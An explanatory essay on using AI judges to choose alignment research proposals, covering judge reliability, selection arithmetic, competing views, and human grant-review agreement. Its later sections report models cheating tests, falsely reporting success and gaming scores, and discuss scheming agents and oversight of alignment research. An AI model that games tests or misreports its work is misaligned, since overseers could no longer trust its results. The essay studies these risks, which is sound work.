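# Using AI judges to select alignment research directions

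## What an AI judge of research does, and how selection is measured

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Researchers propose more of it than anyone can carry out, and language models can now draft further proposals faster than people can read them. An AI judge is a language model that helps choose among research proposals by scoring them or picking the better of two. A funder wants such a judge to have research taste, the ability to tell which questions and approaches deserve effort before anyone does the work. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Research Taste* describes it as an intuition, which is part of why it is hard to test.

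A funder might have 100 alignment proposals and money for 10. Real rounds are similar. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund, with companies, charities and other governments. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of the applications, after expert reviewers and a moderation board had gone through the full proposals.

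First-stage proposals in such a round are short. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants write up to 500 words on the problem, why it matters, how they would solve it and what is new about their approach. They also write up to 500 words on deliverables and timeline and up to 200 on the budget, and list five earlier pieces of work. For example, an applicant might ask whether a monitoring method still catches a model that has learned to hide what it is doing, and promise a working test within a year for £200,000.

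### From a stack of proposals to a ranking

The funder first writes instructions for the judge, including a rubric that lists criteria and describes strong and weak work under each. AISI's five criteria would work: whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. The judge receives the rubric and the text of one or more proposals, and returns a verdict, usually with a few sentences of reasons. It does not run experiments. If the funder removes the applicants' names and track records, the judge has little information for assessing the team.

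*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI judges, describes judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes n candidates and returns a result R, which can be a score, a ranking or a selection. The funder's main choice is n, the number of candidates to give the judge at once.

With n = 1 the judge scores each proposal alone, say from 1 to 10, so 100 proposals need 100 calls to the model. This takes little compute, but the scores tend to fall in a narrow range. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rate 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. Human reviewers had spread these papers over the whole scale, but the model put 97% of them between 6 and 8, and 87 papers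 shared its highest score. A funder with ten grants to award could not use the scores to choose among that many tied proposals. The scores were also noisy. When the same model rated the conference's full set of submissions three times, agreement between runs was only 0.417 on a measure where 1 means identical scores.

With n = 2, the judge compares two proposals and names the better one. *Distill, Debate, Discover*, a 2026 paper on systems that generate research ideas, uses a typical protocol. Its judge compares every pair of proposals on novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness, and gives a brief rationale. The judge may call a tie, is told to ignore length and formatting, and sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

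*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports how often four judges, forced to choose between two texts, chose the same slot again after the texts swapped places, and so picked a different text. The rate ranged from 24% to 53% of pairs. The usual remedy, which Li and colleagues describe, is to count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This removes only the effect of order. According to *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026), such designs average a model's preferences without correcting them.

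The funder still has to turn wins and losses into a list. A common method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a hidden strength s and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of 1 gives the stronger side about a 73% chance. A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to rank AI systems by the proposals they wrote, and it can also rank the proposals themselves. Elo ratings, used in chess, are similar but are updated after every game.

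Comparing all 100 proposals in both orders would take 9,900 calls, but that many aren't needed. Huang and Zhou gave each paper about ten comparisons, which for 100 proposals would mean 500 pairs. However, their comparisons spread the papers out without ranking them more accurately than single scores did. The Elo ranking correlated with human scores at 0.410, about the same as the single scores at 0.422. A Swiss tournament, which matches papers with similar records over a few rounds, did far worse, at 0.080.

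### Agreeing and being right

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same proposal agree. Validity is how closely a judgment tracks what it is supposed to measure, here the real value of the research. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) links random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity. Asking the judge five times and averaging the answers reduces random error but not systematic error.

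Two AI judges can agree about a research design and both be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,099 ICLR submissions, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. Conference reviewers had given 458 of the papers low marks for soundness. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B approved 98.0% of those and OpenAI's GPT-4o approved 94.5%, so both models must have approved at least 92.5% of the weak designs. A funder who consulted both about one of those designs would have taken the second approval as confirmation of the first.

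These approvals were counted as false based on the scores of reviewers who had seen whole papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the designs from the plan alone. Measured against these researchers' judgments, the 12 models' false-approval rate still averaged 64.8%, compared with 74.0% against the reviewers' scores on the full set. Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem either. When the prompt told models to reject a design unless it was clearly strong, false approvals fell to 19.9%, but approvals of sound designs fell from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 under ordinary instructions, rejected every design under the stricter ones.

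Consistency can even hide a judge's faults. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges across about 541,000 judgments. Two of them repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but were strongly biased towards one position on the page. The worse of the two, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position about 69% of the time. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. It tested seven judges on edited scientific claims. The judges correctly kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when a claim was reworded without changing its meaning. But when small edits made a claim broader or more certain, which should have changed the verdict, they changed it only 31.9% of the time.

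### What counts as the right answer

Measuring validity requires comparing the judge's judgments with labels, the recorded answers a judge is trained on or scored against. Nobody can look up the real value of a proposal, so every label is a proxy for it.

Expert preference is the easiest label to collect, and *TASTE*, a benchmark of AI safety proposals (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), uses it. It records what looks good to informed people before the work starts, so it doesn't measure whether the idea works. Informed people also differ. Agreement among grant reviewers is low, and in *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for the same 50 proposals correlated at 0.56. The three best AI judges in that study correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. This comparison slightly favors the judges, because an average of two people is a steadier target than one person, but it gives a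 fair idea of how well current judges match expert opinion.

Scoring proposals by their experimental results still involves some opinion, because whether an experiment succeeds depends partly on the threshold someone chose. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI agents proposed 415 small experiments and stated in advance what result each should reach. Other agents then attempted all of them, including those ranked last. In one case, four experiments tested the same idea, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. The three that required a difference of 5 percentage points passed, and the one that required 8 failed. Failure also doesn't reliably show that an experiment was wasted, since reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold. Nor does a result reveal much about whether the question was worth asking. Alignment research is harder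 still to score this way because much of it concerns risks from future systems, and AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may not hold up on later ones.

Citations and publication carry some information about importance, but only several years later. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) matched AI-generated ideas to papers that appeared in the following 30 months and scored the ideas by those papers' citations and venues. Ideas that an AI judge had rated more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang takes this as a sign that AI judges overrate novel-sounding ideas. That may be right, but an idea that nobody pursued earns no credit under this scoring, however good it was. If novel ideas are pursued less often, this could also explain the correlation. Citations also depend on fashion and the size of a field, so work in a small field such as alignment will score poorly.

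### The gain from selection

Suppose the funder takes the ten proposals with the highest scores. A short formula gives the expected benefit:

average quality of the chosen = r × i.

Quality is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, above the pool's mean. The correlation between the judge's scores and true value, r, ranges from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one. The selection intensity, i, depends only on the share chosen. The formula comes from animal and plant breeding, where Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, gives it as intensity times accuracy times spread. Cabrera and Raju (2001), in *Utility analysis*, apply the same formula to employers choosing among job applicants.

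If scores follow a normal distribution, i, the average score of those selected, is about 1.75 for the top 10% (slightly less in a pool of 100). A judge with r = 0.2 then yields 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35, and a judge with r = 0.5 yields 0.88. The same assumptions also determine how many of the ten truly best proposals are among the ten funded, and the judge's pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which it picks the better proposal. For randomly drawn pairs, that accuracy is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

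| Judge | r | Average quality of the ten funded | True top ten among them | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.7 | 56% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.88 | 3.2 | 67% |
| Perfect | 1 | 1.75 | 10 | 100% |

Even the weak judge is worth using, because it takes some computing time and raises the typical funded project from the middle of the pool to about the 64th percentile. But it misses more than eight of the ten best proposals, and the moderate judge misses nearly seven. Funding a smaller share of proposals makes up for little of this. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% increases i by only about half, to 2.67, while raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the benefit by two and a half.

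It is hard to tell from the *IdeaScientist* figures which row applies to a present-day judge, because they are correlations with expert opinion, while r in the formula is a correlation with true value. Suppose, for illustration, that expert opinion correlates with true value at 0.4, and that the judge's scores are related to true value only through what they share with expert opinion. A judge that correlates with expert opinion at 0.55 then has r = 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, which puts it in the weak judge's row of the table.

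The same r can also be much more useful for screening, which means removing weak proposals from a pool, than for picking the best ones. If the moderate judge discards the lowest-scoring 50 of the 100 proposals and leaves the rest to human readers, on average more than eight of the ten best survive, and the humans have half as much to read. When the same judge is asked to pick the ten best, it finds three of them.

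These calculations assume that both true value and scores are normally distributed, and that the judge is equally informative all the way up the scale, which real judges may not be. A judge that perfectly separates the better half of the pool from the worse half, but cannot tell the proposals within either half apart, has a correlation of 0.80 with true value, so the formula predicts a gain of 1.40. But the funder has to draw ten at random from the 50 proposals the judge approved, and gains only 0.80 on average. Huang and Zhou found bunched scores, so this problem could arise in practice, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) cites evidence that a judge's overall agreement with people can mispredict how good its top picks are. Research value may also be lopsided, with a handful of projects worth more than all the others together. In that case the return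 on the whole round depends on whether the judge recognises those few, and an r calculated over the full pool is a poor measure of that.

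## Four views on letting AI choose alignment research

People who want to speed up alignment research disagree about how much of the choice of research directions to leave to AI. Some would let a trained judge make the whole decision, while others would only let it remove weak proposals. A group at AISI doubts that anyone, human or AI, can judge such research reliably enough. A fourth view is that researchers should do less judging altogether, because trying an idea now takes few resources.

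### Delegate to trained judges

The case for delegation begins with a shortage of people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment because Anthropic, where they did the work, has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. They built AI agents that propose and run experiments on their own, but somebody has to sort the ideas such agents produce. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, call filtering hundreds of AI-generated ideas a new bottleneck. If people must read every proposal, adding agents mostly increases the number of proposals waiting to be read.

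Delay could also be dangerous. In an April 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about a period in which AI labour greatly speeds up the development of more capable systems. If safety work still depended on slow, scarce humans then, they would probably run out of time. Carlsmith is writing about alignment research as a whole, which includes choosing what to work on.

The case for letting AI choose alignment research is stronger if people choose poorly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in language processing which of two methods had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The majority vote of five specialists did no better than chance, and a model that the team trained for the task beat them. One explanation is that people learn this skill from experience, which accumulates slowly. The specialists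 had published an average of 18.6 papers each, while the model had learned from 6,000 past comparisons. The team also suggests that a model can pick up patterns across papers that are too subtle for people to notice. Training seems to be essential, since models without it performed close to chance.

They add that any accuracy above chance is valuable because it helps a laboratory decide which experiments to run first. This is a modest use of a judge, since a laboratory can return to a low-ranked idea next month, whereas an applicant who doesn't get one of ten available grants may never do the work.

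One objection is that published papers mostly report what worked, so a model trained on them gets few examples of promising ideas that failed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that automated researchers log every negative result and dead end, and that developers can train later systems on those logs. The number of labels would then grow with the number of ideas.

A larger gap remains between this evidence and the choices an alignment fund would make. The forecasters were trained on labels from benchmark scores, and much alignment research has no such score. Delegation therefore also depends on whether research taste learned where results are measurable carries over to research where they are not. In an online discussion of their benchmark, Baig and colleagues call this uncertain. They suspect that models would already be much stronger if training on one hard-to-verify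 kind of research transferred easily to others. Even Wen, Qiu and colleagues would leave vague, risky bets to researchers, because they think these most need human judgment. They want to hand over well-specified problems to give researchers more time for those bets.

### Let AI screen and people choose

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) make the case for dividing the work. In their experiment with MIT Solve, which holds contests for social ventures, volunteers and experts screened entries with or without advice from GPT-4.

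Lane and colleagues start from the problem that decision-makers fall back on shortcuts when their organisation receives more ideas than it can handle. The realistic alternative to an AI screen is therefore often a hurried human one. A model doesn't get tired over hundreds of applications, but it can still be inconsistent. In Huang and Zhou's test, a model's repeated scores for the same papers agreed poorly. However, those scores were overall ratings of quality, and Lane and colleagues make their claim about narrower checks.

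Lane and colleagues separate objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which depend on interpretation and personal judgment. For an alignment proposal, the objective questions might include whether the budget is within the limit and whether the plan names a deliverable. The importance of the problem is a subjective question. In the experiment, people working without advice agreed with 59% of GPT-4's rejections on objective grounds and only 24% of its rejections on subjective grounds. Lane and colleagues conclude that a model could filter on objective criteria before people see the entries, while subjective decisions need human oversight. The figures support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to, because agreement doesn't show who was right. Some screeners said in interviews that people tend to give an entry the benefit of the doubt, so part of the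 gap may reflect leniency.

Rejecting a strong proposal during screening is also worse than passing a weak one, because nobody looks at the rejected proposal again, while the weak one only takes some of a later reader's time. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* treats wrongful passes as the safer error, and the organisation's own tool refers doubtful entries to staff. A funder can likewise let the judge reject only the proposals it scores lowest. As the arithmetic of selection showed, even a moderately accurate judge rejects few of the best proposals this way.

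This arrangement works only if people actually make the choices. GPT-4 generates its written reasons by the same process as its verdicts, and Lane and colleagues warn that the reasons may be plausible but unsound. Screeners followed the model's subjective recommendations more often when reasons came with them. Several screeners asked to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which would take more time but protect their independence. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* warns that a persuasive rationale may lead reviewers to dismiss an unconventional idea with high potential.

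This view is weak, at least for alignment, because objective criteria may not screen out many proposals. A language model can easily write a proposal with a sensible budget, a clear deliverable and a tidy timeline, and a checklist will miss an experiment that could never answer its question. The judges that Ho and colleagues tested approved most of the weak experimental designs, although experimental design might seem technical enough to leave to a model. Screening will save much reading only if the judge also does some of the subjective work.

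### Do not rely on such judgments in alignment

Four researchers at AISI make the most developed argument against relying on such judgments. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and each generation of agents helps establish that the next is safe. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be disastrously wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

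They first place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts agree on whether someone has done it correctly. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. Deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy, because it has no clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree.

Finding buses in pictures is a fuzzy task, since it is hard to specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus. People can still supervise a model that does it, because they recognise buses reliably. Hard-to-supervise tasks are the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, despite a lack of evidence. It took Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 to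 change their minds.

Alignment has many such tasks because researchers can't directly observe what they care about. They can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful one. They also have to combine evidence. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new agent is not scheming, but they all assume the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, the error undermines all ten, and a reader who treated them as independent will be far too confident.

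In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues name steering a body of research as another important hard-to-supervise task. They mean deciding whether individual directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. A funder would ask an AI judge to make the first of these decisions.

#### Why approval doesn't show correctness

A developer can train a model on a fuzzy task by having people rate its answers and rewarding the ones they like. If the raters share a mistaken belief, the model learns to give answers that fit that belief, and the same people then check its work. A judge trained on expert preferences may likewise agree closely with the experts and share their mistakes.

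Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors would be harder to catch. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might include the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes. They also produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry and may overlook links between the results. Eventually, a correct solution for superhuman systems might depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

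These are mostly predictions. The paper does cite measurements from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Testers caught those cases, so they show that models err under pressure, but not that the errors escape review. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

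#### Why trial and error may not help

Physicists were wrong about the aether, and later experiments exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't safely rely on this kind of correction, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before the mistake is found.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of AISI's alignment team, attributes the difficulty to a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while a petri dish test is safe but may not predict what happens in a body. Developers who want more capable AI have options in between. They can let a model trade with pretend money, then with real money, and at worst face financial or legal trouble. They can eventually use benchmark scores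 to judge even something as vague as whether a capabilities idea is any good. Alignment researchers may have no such middle options, only direct tests where failure is catastrophic and proxies of doubtful value.

Agents would therefore have to perform hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train them for this, both with unsolved problems. One is to train on an easier task and rely on the skill transferring to the harder one. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it can then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model learns little about honesty. And no one can check whether the skill transferred without an independent way to evaluate the harder task. A judge that learns from benchmark results and then ranks alignment proposals depends on the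 same kind of transfer.

The other way is scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to evaluate alone. A method might break a hard question into easier ones, or have two models debate it. Some of the easier questions will still need judgment, though, and existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

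#### How much of this applies to funding

The catastrophe in this argument comes from a wrong safety assessment. A wrong funding decision is much less serious. A bad grant wastes money and perhaps a year, and the funder may well notice the mistake. Missed opportunities are harder to notice. If a judge undervalues the same kind of work in every round, nobody does that work, so no result ever shows that the judge was wrong. Later safety assessments would then rest on narrower evidence, which is the same problem as with the ten papers.

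Human panels can make systematic errors too. Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors whoever performs these tasks, and a commenter on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* similarly argues that people also find it hard to work on alignment without a measurable goal. The case against AI judges in particular therefore depends on whether their errors are worse or harder to catch than human errors.

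A funder could also respond by trusting the judge less. Progress would be slower, but that is better than false confidence. This approach works well only against random error. If the judge always prefers the same kind of proposal, giving it less weight reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks the difficulty is concentrated in one part of the field. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some projects aim to move a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. In others, as in ordinary science, researchers run an experiment, argue over what it means, and test the rival interpretations with more experiments. Carlsmith calls this sort of alignment work empirical, and thinks it is about as hard to evaluate as work in biology or physics, where experts have a good record of recognising progress. Companies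 also have strong commercial reasons to automate those sciences, so they will have to work on the same evaluation problems.

The remaining category is conceptual research, where experiments and formal proofs don't help much and people can only think and argue. Philosophy is the standard example. In alignment, Carlsmith includes threat models, overall strategies and the early proposals for overseeing AI through debate. People have a weaker record here, and their disagreements can last indefinitely. But conceptual topics can become empirical. Deceptive behaviour in AI was once largely theoretical, and researchers can now study it in real models. Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research will speed this up by testing oversight methods that people can then use on conceptual work.

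Carlsmith's optimism doesn't fully apply to judging proposals. Empirical research is easier to evaluate because it produces results, but a proposal has none yet. He lists prioritising between experiments among the skills of ordinary science, but elsewhere he says conceptual work can help prioritise between empirical projects. Both descriptions seem right, for different decisions. Choosing which monitoring method to test next is a fairly ordinary scientific decision, and the result will soon show whether it was a good one, but the question of whether the field should fund monitoring at all is closer to philosophy. His optimism would therefore apply more to an AI judge that compares similar empirical proposals than to one that chooses between research areas.

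Bowkis and colleagues would question even that, noting that apparently crisp work is full of judgment calls. When an agent searches for ways to make a model misbehave, it has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. A reply to Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capabilities researchers can ultimately test their work against objective measures such as revenue, and can try again if they fail. Alignment researchers, it says, have only human judgment to rely on, which may be faulty, and they may not get a second attempt.

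Part of this dispute is about how AI will develop. The AISI note says much depends on whether lessons from today's models will hold for superhuman ones, and on whether models change gradually. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can keep checking their methods and judges against new evidence. After a sudden jump in capability, they would be relying on judgments they had tested only on much weaker systems.

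### Judge less

Wen, Qiu and colleagues question the assumption behind all of this, that somebody must predict which ideas are good. Their nine agents worked on one problem, how to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one, at about $22 per agent-hour. At that price, testing 100 ideas for 20 agent-hours each would cost $44,000, far less than one £200,000 grant.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also found reasons to distrust judgments made before experiments. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress than when they started from loose directions and worked out the details as they went. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed, and agents without a fixed plan could change course after the first bad signs. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers conclude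 that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs taste or "just diversity".

The argument holds only where a trial is cheap, quick and harmless, and where its result measures something that matters. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a problem with a clear score, which they say most alignment research lacks. Even so, their agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and one of the best ideas produced no clear improvement on a production-scale model. Even with trials, someone has to decide which score to trust, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the key bottleneck.

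Many proposals are too slow or expensive to try out. If judges can't tell which of these are better, a funder can choose among them by lottery. A partial lottery removes the weak proposals and then draws at random among some or all of the rest. It makes sense if reviewers can recognise clearly bad work but can't rank what is left. Ranking the remaining proposals would then take effort without improving the selection. It can also do harm, because a judge that can't detect quality may still favour fashionable topics or a certain style of writing. A random draw avoids these biases, and applicants can't influence it.

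Even a weak judge picks better projects, on average, than a random draw, which weakens the argument for lotteries. But screening usually leaves a judge with less information for choosing among proposals, because those that remain are more alike. Lotteries are most attractive when reviewers cannot tell the proposals apart.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Is there a quality signal to learn? Delegation requires that something in the text of a proposal predicts its value. If nothing does, training a judge is pointless and a lottery loses nothing.

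2. Do AI judges find that signal? The fair comparison is with the people who would otherwise decide, who make mistakes of their own.

3. Does the skill carry over to alignment? Most of the available labels come from other kinds of research. Carlsmith's distinction suggests asking this separately for empirical and conceptual proposals, while Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone yet has a good way to check the answer for the hardest cases.

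4. Does it survive proposals written to please the judge? A judge may do well on proposals that people wrote for human readers and do worse once applicants, or the models they use, learn what it rewards.

5. Does a shared judge narrow the field? Ten human reviewers have different blind spots. If many funders consult the same model, an idea that it undervalues may find no support anywhere, and this could happen even if the model is more accurate than any one of the reviewers it replaced.

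## How far human grant reviewers agree

An AI judge would take over some of the work that panels of researchers do now, and researchers' past scores are the most obvious labels to train it on. It therefore matters how often two qualified people agree about the same proposal. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of medical research.

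### Twenty-five applications

In a study published in 2018, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 43 reviewers to score 25 NIH applications from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) and write critiques. They used a linear mixed-effects model to split the variation in the 83 scores into differences between applications and differences among scores for the same application. The share that comes from differences between applications measures reliability, and it would be 1 if reviewers always gave an application the same score. The researchers estimated it at 0, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. People have since used this result to argue that peer review is arbitrary.

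Reviewers agreed no better in their written critiques. They disagreed about the strengths and weaknesses of the same application, and about how many weaknesses warranted a given score. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes an investigator who found this surprising because each reviewer followed their own habits consistently.

Members of the same team had already described what happens when such reviewers meet. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 experienced reviewers, divided them into four panels, and gave the panels a common pool of 25 cancer-research applications. NIH had funded 16 of these at the first attempt. The other nine were rejected first versions of applications that it funded later. (The two papers are so alike in design that they are probably two analyses of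 one experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.)

The panels followed NIH's procedure. Three reviewers independently scored each application, and the panel then discussed only the half with the best average scores. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other panel members scored the application too.

To measure agreement, Pier and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

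α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

For numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared gap between two scores for the same application. Chance disagreement is the average squared gap between any two scores in the whole set. Suppose one application gets a 2 and a 3 and another gets a 6 and a 7. Observed disagreement is 1, chance disagreement is 11.3, and alpha is 0.91. If the first application instead gets a 2 and a 6 and the second gets a 3 and a 7, alpha is −0.41, so reviewers disagree more than they would if the scores had been assigned at random. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or higher counts as reliable, and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

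Before the meetings, alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.084 among individual reviewers. After discussion, it averaged 0.665 within panels, almost enough for tentative conclusions. The panels' average scores agreed slightly before the meetings, with an alpha of 0.231, but this fell to −0.052 after discussion.

### Why talking helps in only one room

One application, which the team called Molloy, started with an average score of 3.0 in two of the panels. In one of them, the three reviewers announced final scores of 4. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score to give, and all three reviewers immediately changed their scores to 5. The other panel's final score was 3.

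Another application, Abel, had average scores between 2.0 and 3.7 before the panels met. After discussion, one panel gave it 2.0, close to the best possible score, while a second gave it 2.9 and a third 5.0. The fourth never discussed Abel because early scores put it in the bottom half of that panel's applications.

NIH's scale attaches a single adjective to each number and leaves reviewers to decide what the adjective means. Each panel settles what a 4 means during discussion, but that understanding doesn't carry over to other panels. Discussion therefore reduces the differences between individual reviewers but adds a shift shared by the whole panel, which averaging the panel's scores can't remove. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that the time a panel spent talking about scores correlated at 0.94 with how far its reviewers converged. The study had only four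 panels, so this result is suggestive at best.

NIH expects panel members to score within the range that the three assigned reviewers have just announced, and anyone who scores outside it has to tell the panel. This rule also produces some of the agreement automatically, but it can't explain all of the change, since agreement among the three assigned reviewers rose from 0.090 to 0.553.

### Were the applications too similar?

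The main objection to these results is statistical. Reliability is the ratio

τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance in quality between applications and σ² is the variance of reviewers' errors. If the applications are all good, τ² is small and the ratio falls towards zero, however careful the reviewers are. A bathroom scale that is off by a kilogram either way can rank a random group of adults by weight quite well, but it will fail with a group of jockeys. All 25 applications in the Wisconsin experiment won funding sooner or later, which puts them in roughly the top 18% of what NIH receives.

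Statisticians measured how far reviewers agreed on 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. A single review, before any discussion, had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three reviews had a reliability of 0.61. A smaller set from another reviewing body gave almost the same figures. When the statisticians kept only the best-scoring applications, the reliability estimate dropped to zero once fewer than about 70% remained.

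This refutes the claim that reviewers can't tell good applications from bad ones. But the demonstration probably overstates the effect, because it ranked applications by the same scores it used to measure agreement. Applications reach the top group partly through lucky scores, so selecting by those scores narrows the spread of average scores more than the spread of true quality. If quality and errors are normally distributed and single reviews have a reliability of 0.34, the estimated agreement is zero for the top half, chosen by the average of three scores. But new reviewers reading the same applications would agree at about 0.24, or about 0.21 for the top 18%.

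A narrow range therefore explains part of the Wisconsin result, though on these assumptions it doesn't explain why measured agreement was zero. Real scores bunch near the good end of the scale, which would lower measured agreement further. The sample was also small, and with two or three reviewers per application, the usual method can estimate agreement as exactly zero when the true value is higher. Reviewers probably agree somewhat about a whole pool and much less about its best proposals, which are the ones a funder with ten grants for 100 proposals has to choose among.

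*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger experiment that deliberately included weaker applications. The experiment used scores from 412 scientists on 48 NIH proposals in 12 areas of science. NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt, and the other half were first versions that it had turned down. About 26 scientists read each proposal, so the estimates are much firmer than those from Wisconsin's 83 scores. For overall impact, the score that matters most for funding, the average of three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.2. It would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

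The objection about range applies here too, though less strongly. NIH eventually funded revised versions of the 24 rejected proposals, so the truly weak ones are missing. But the original NIH panels had given the 48 proposals scores from 1.4 to 5.7, so the applications were not near-identical.

Agreement also varied by criterion. Reviewers agreed least about the significance of the research, where a reliability of 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers, and most about the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judge investigators by counting publications and past grants. Reviewers who count the same things would agree even if the counts have little to do with the proposal.

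### Evidence from other funders

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews, covering every application that four Norwegian funders assessed from 2013 to 2024. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Applications typically had three to five reviewers, and the reliability of their average score was 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

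Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that reviewers with specialist knowledge would agree more, but found that they disagreed roughly 15% more. This may be because specialists notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or because funders send them the hardest applications.

Some funders report much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers of proposals to a large European fellowship scheme agreed very well, both before and after they met, and suggests that this may partly reflect the high quality of the proposals. If nearly all proposals are good and get high scores, the scores will be close together but won't help anyone choose between proposals. At the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, for example, reviewers' scores for the same application were closer together than at any of the other three funders, but reliability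 was the lowest because scores for different applications were also close together.

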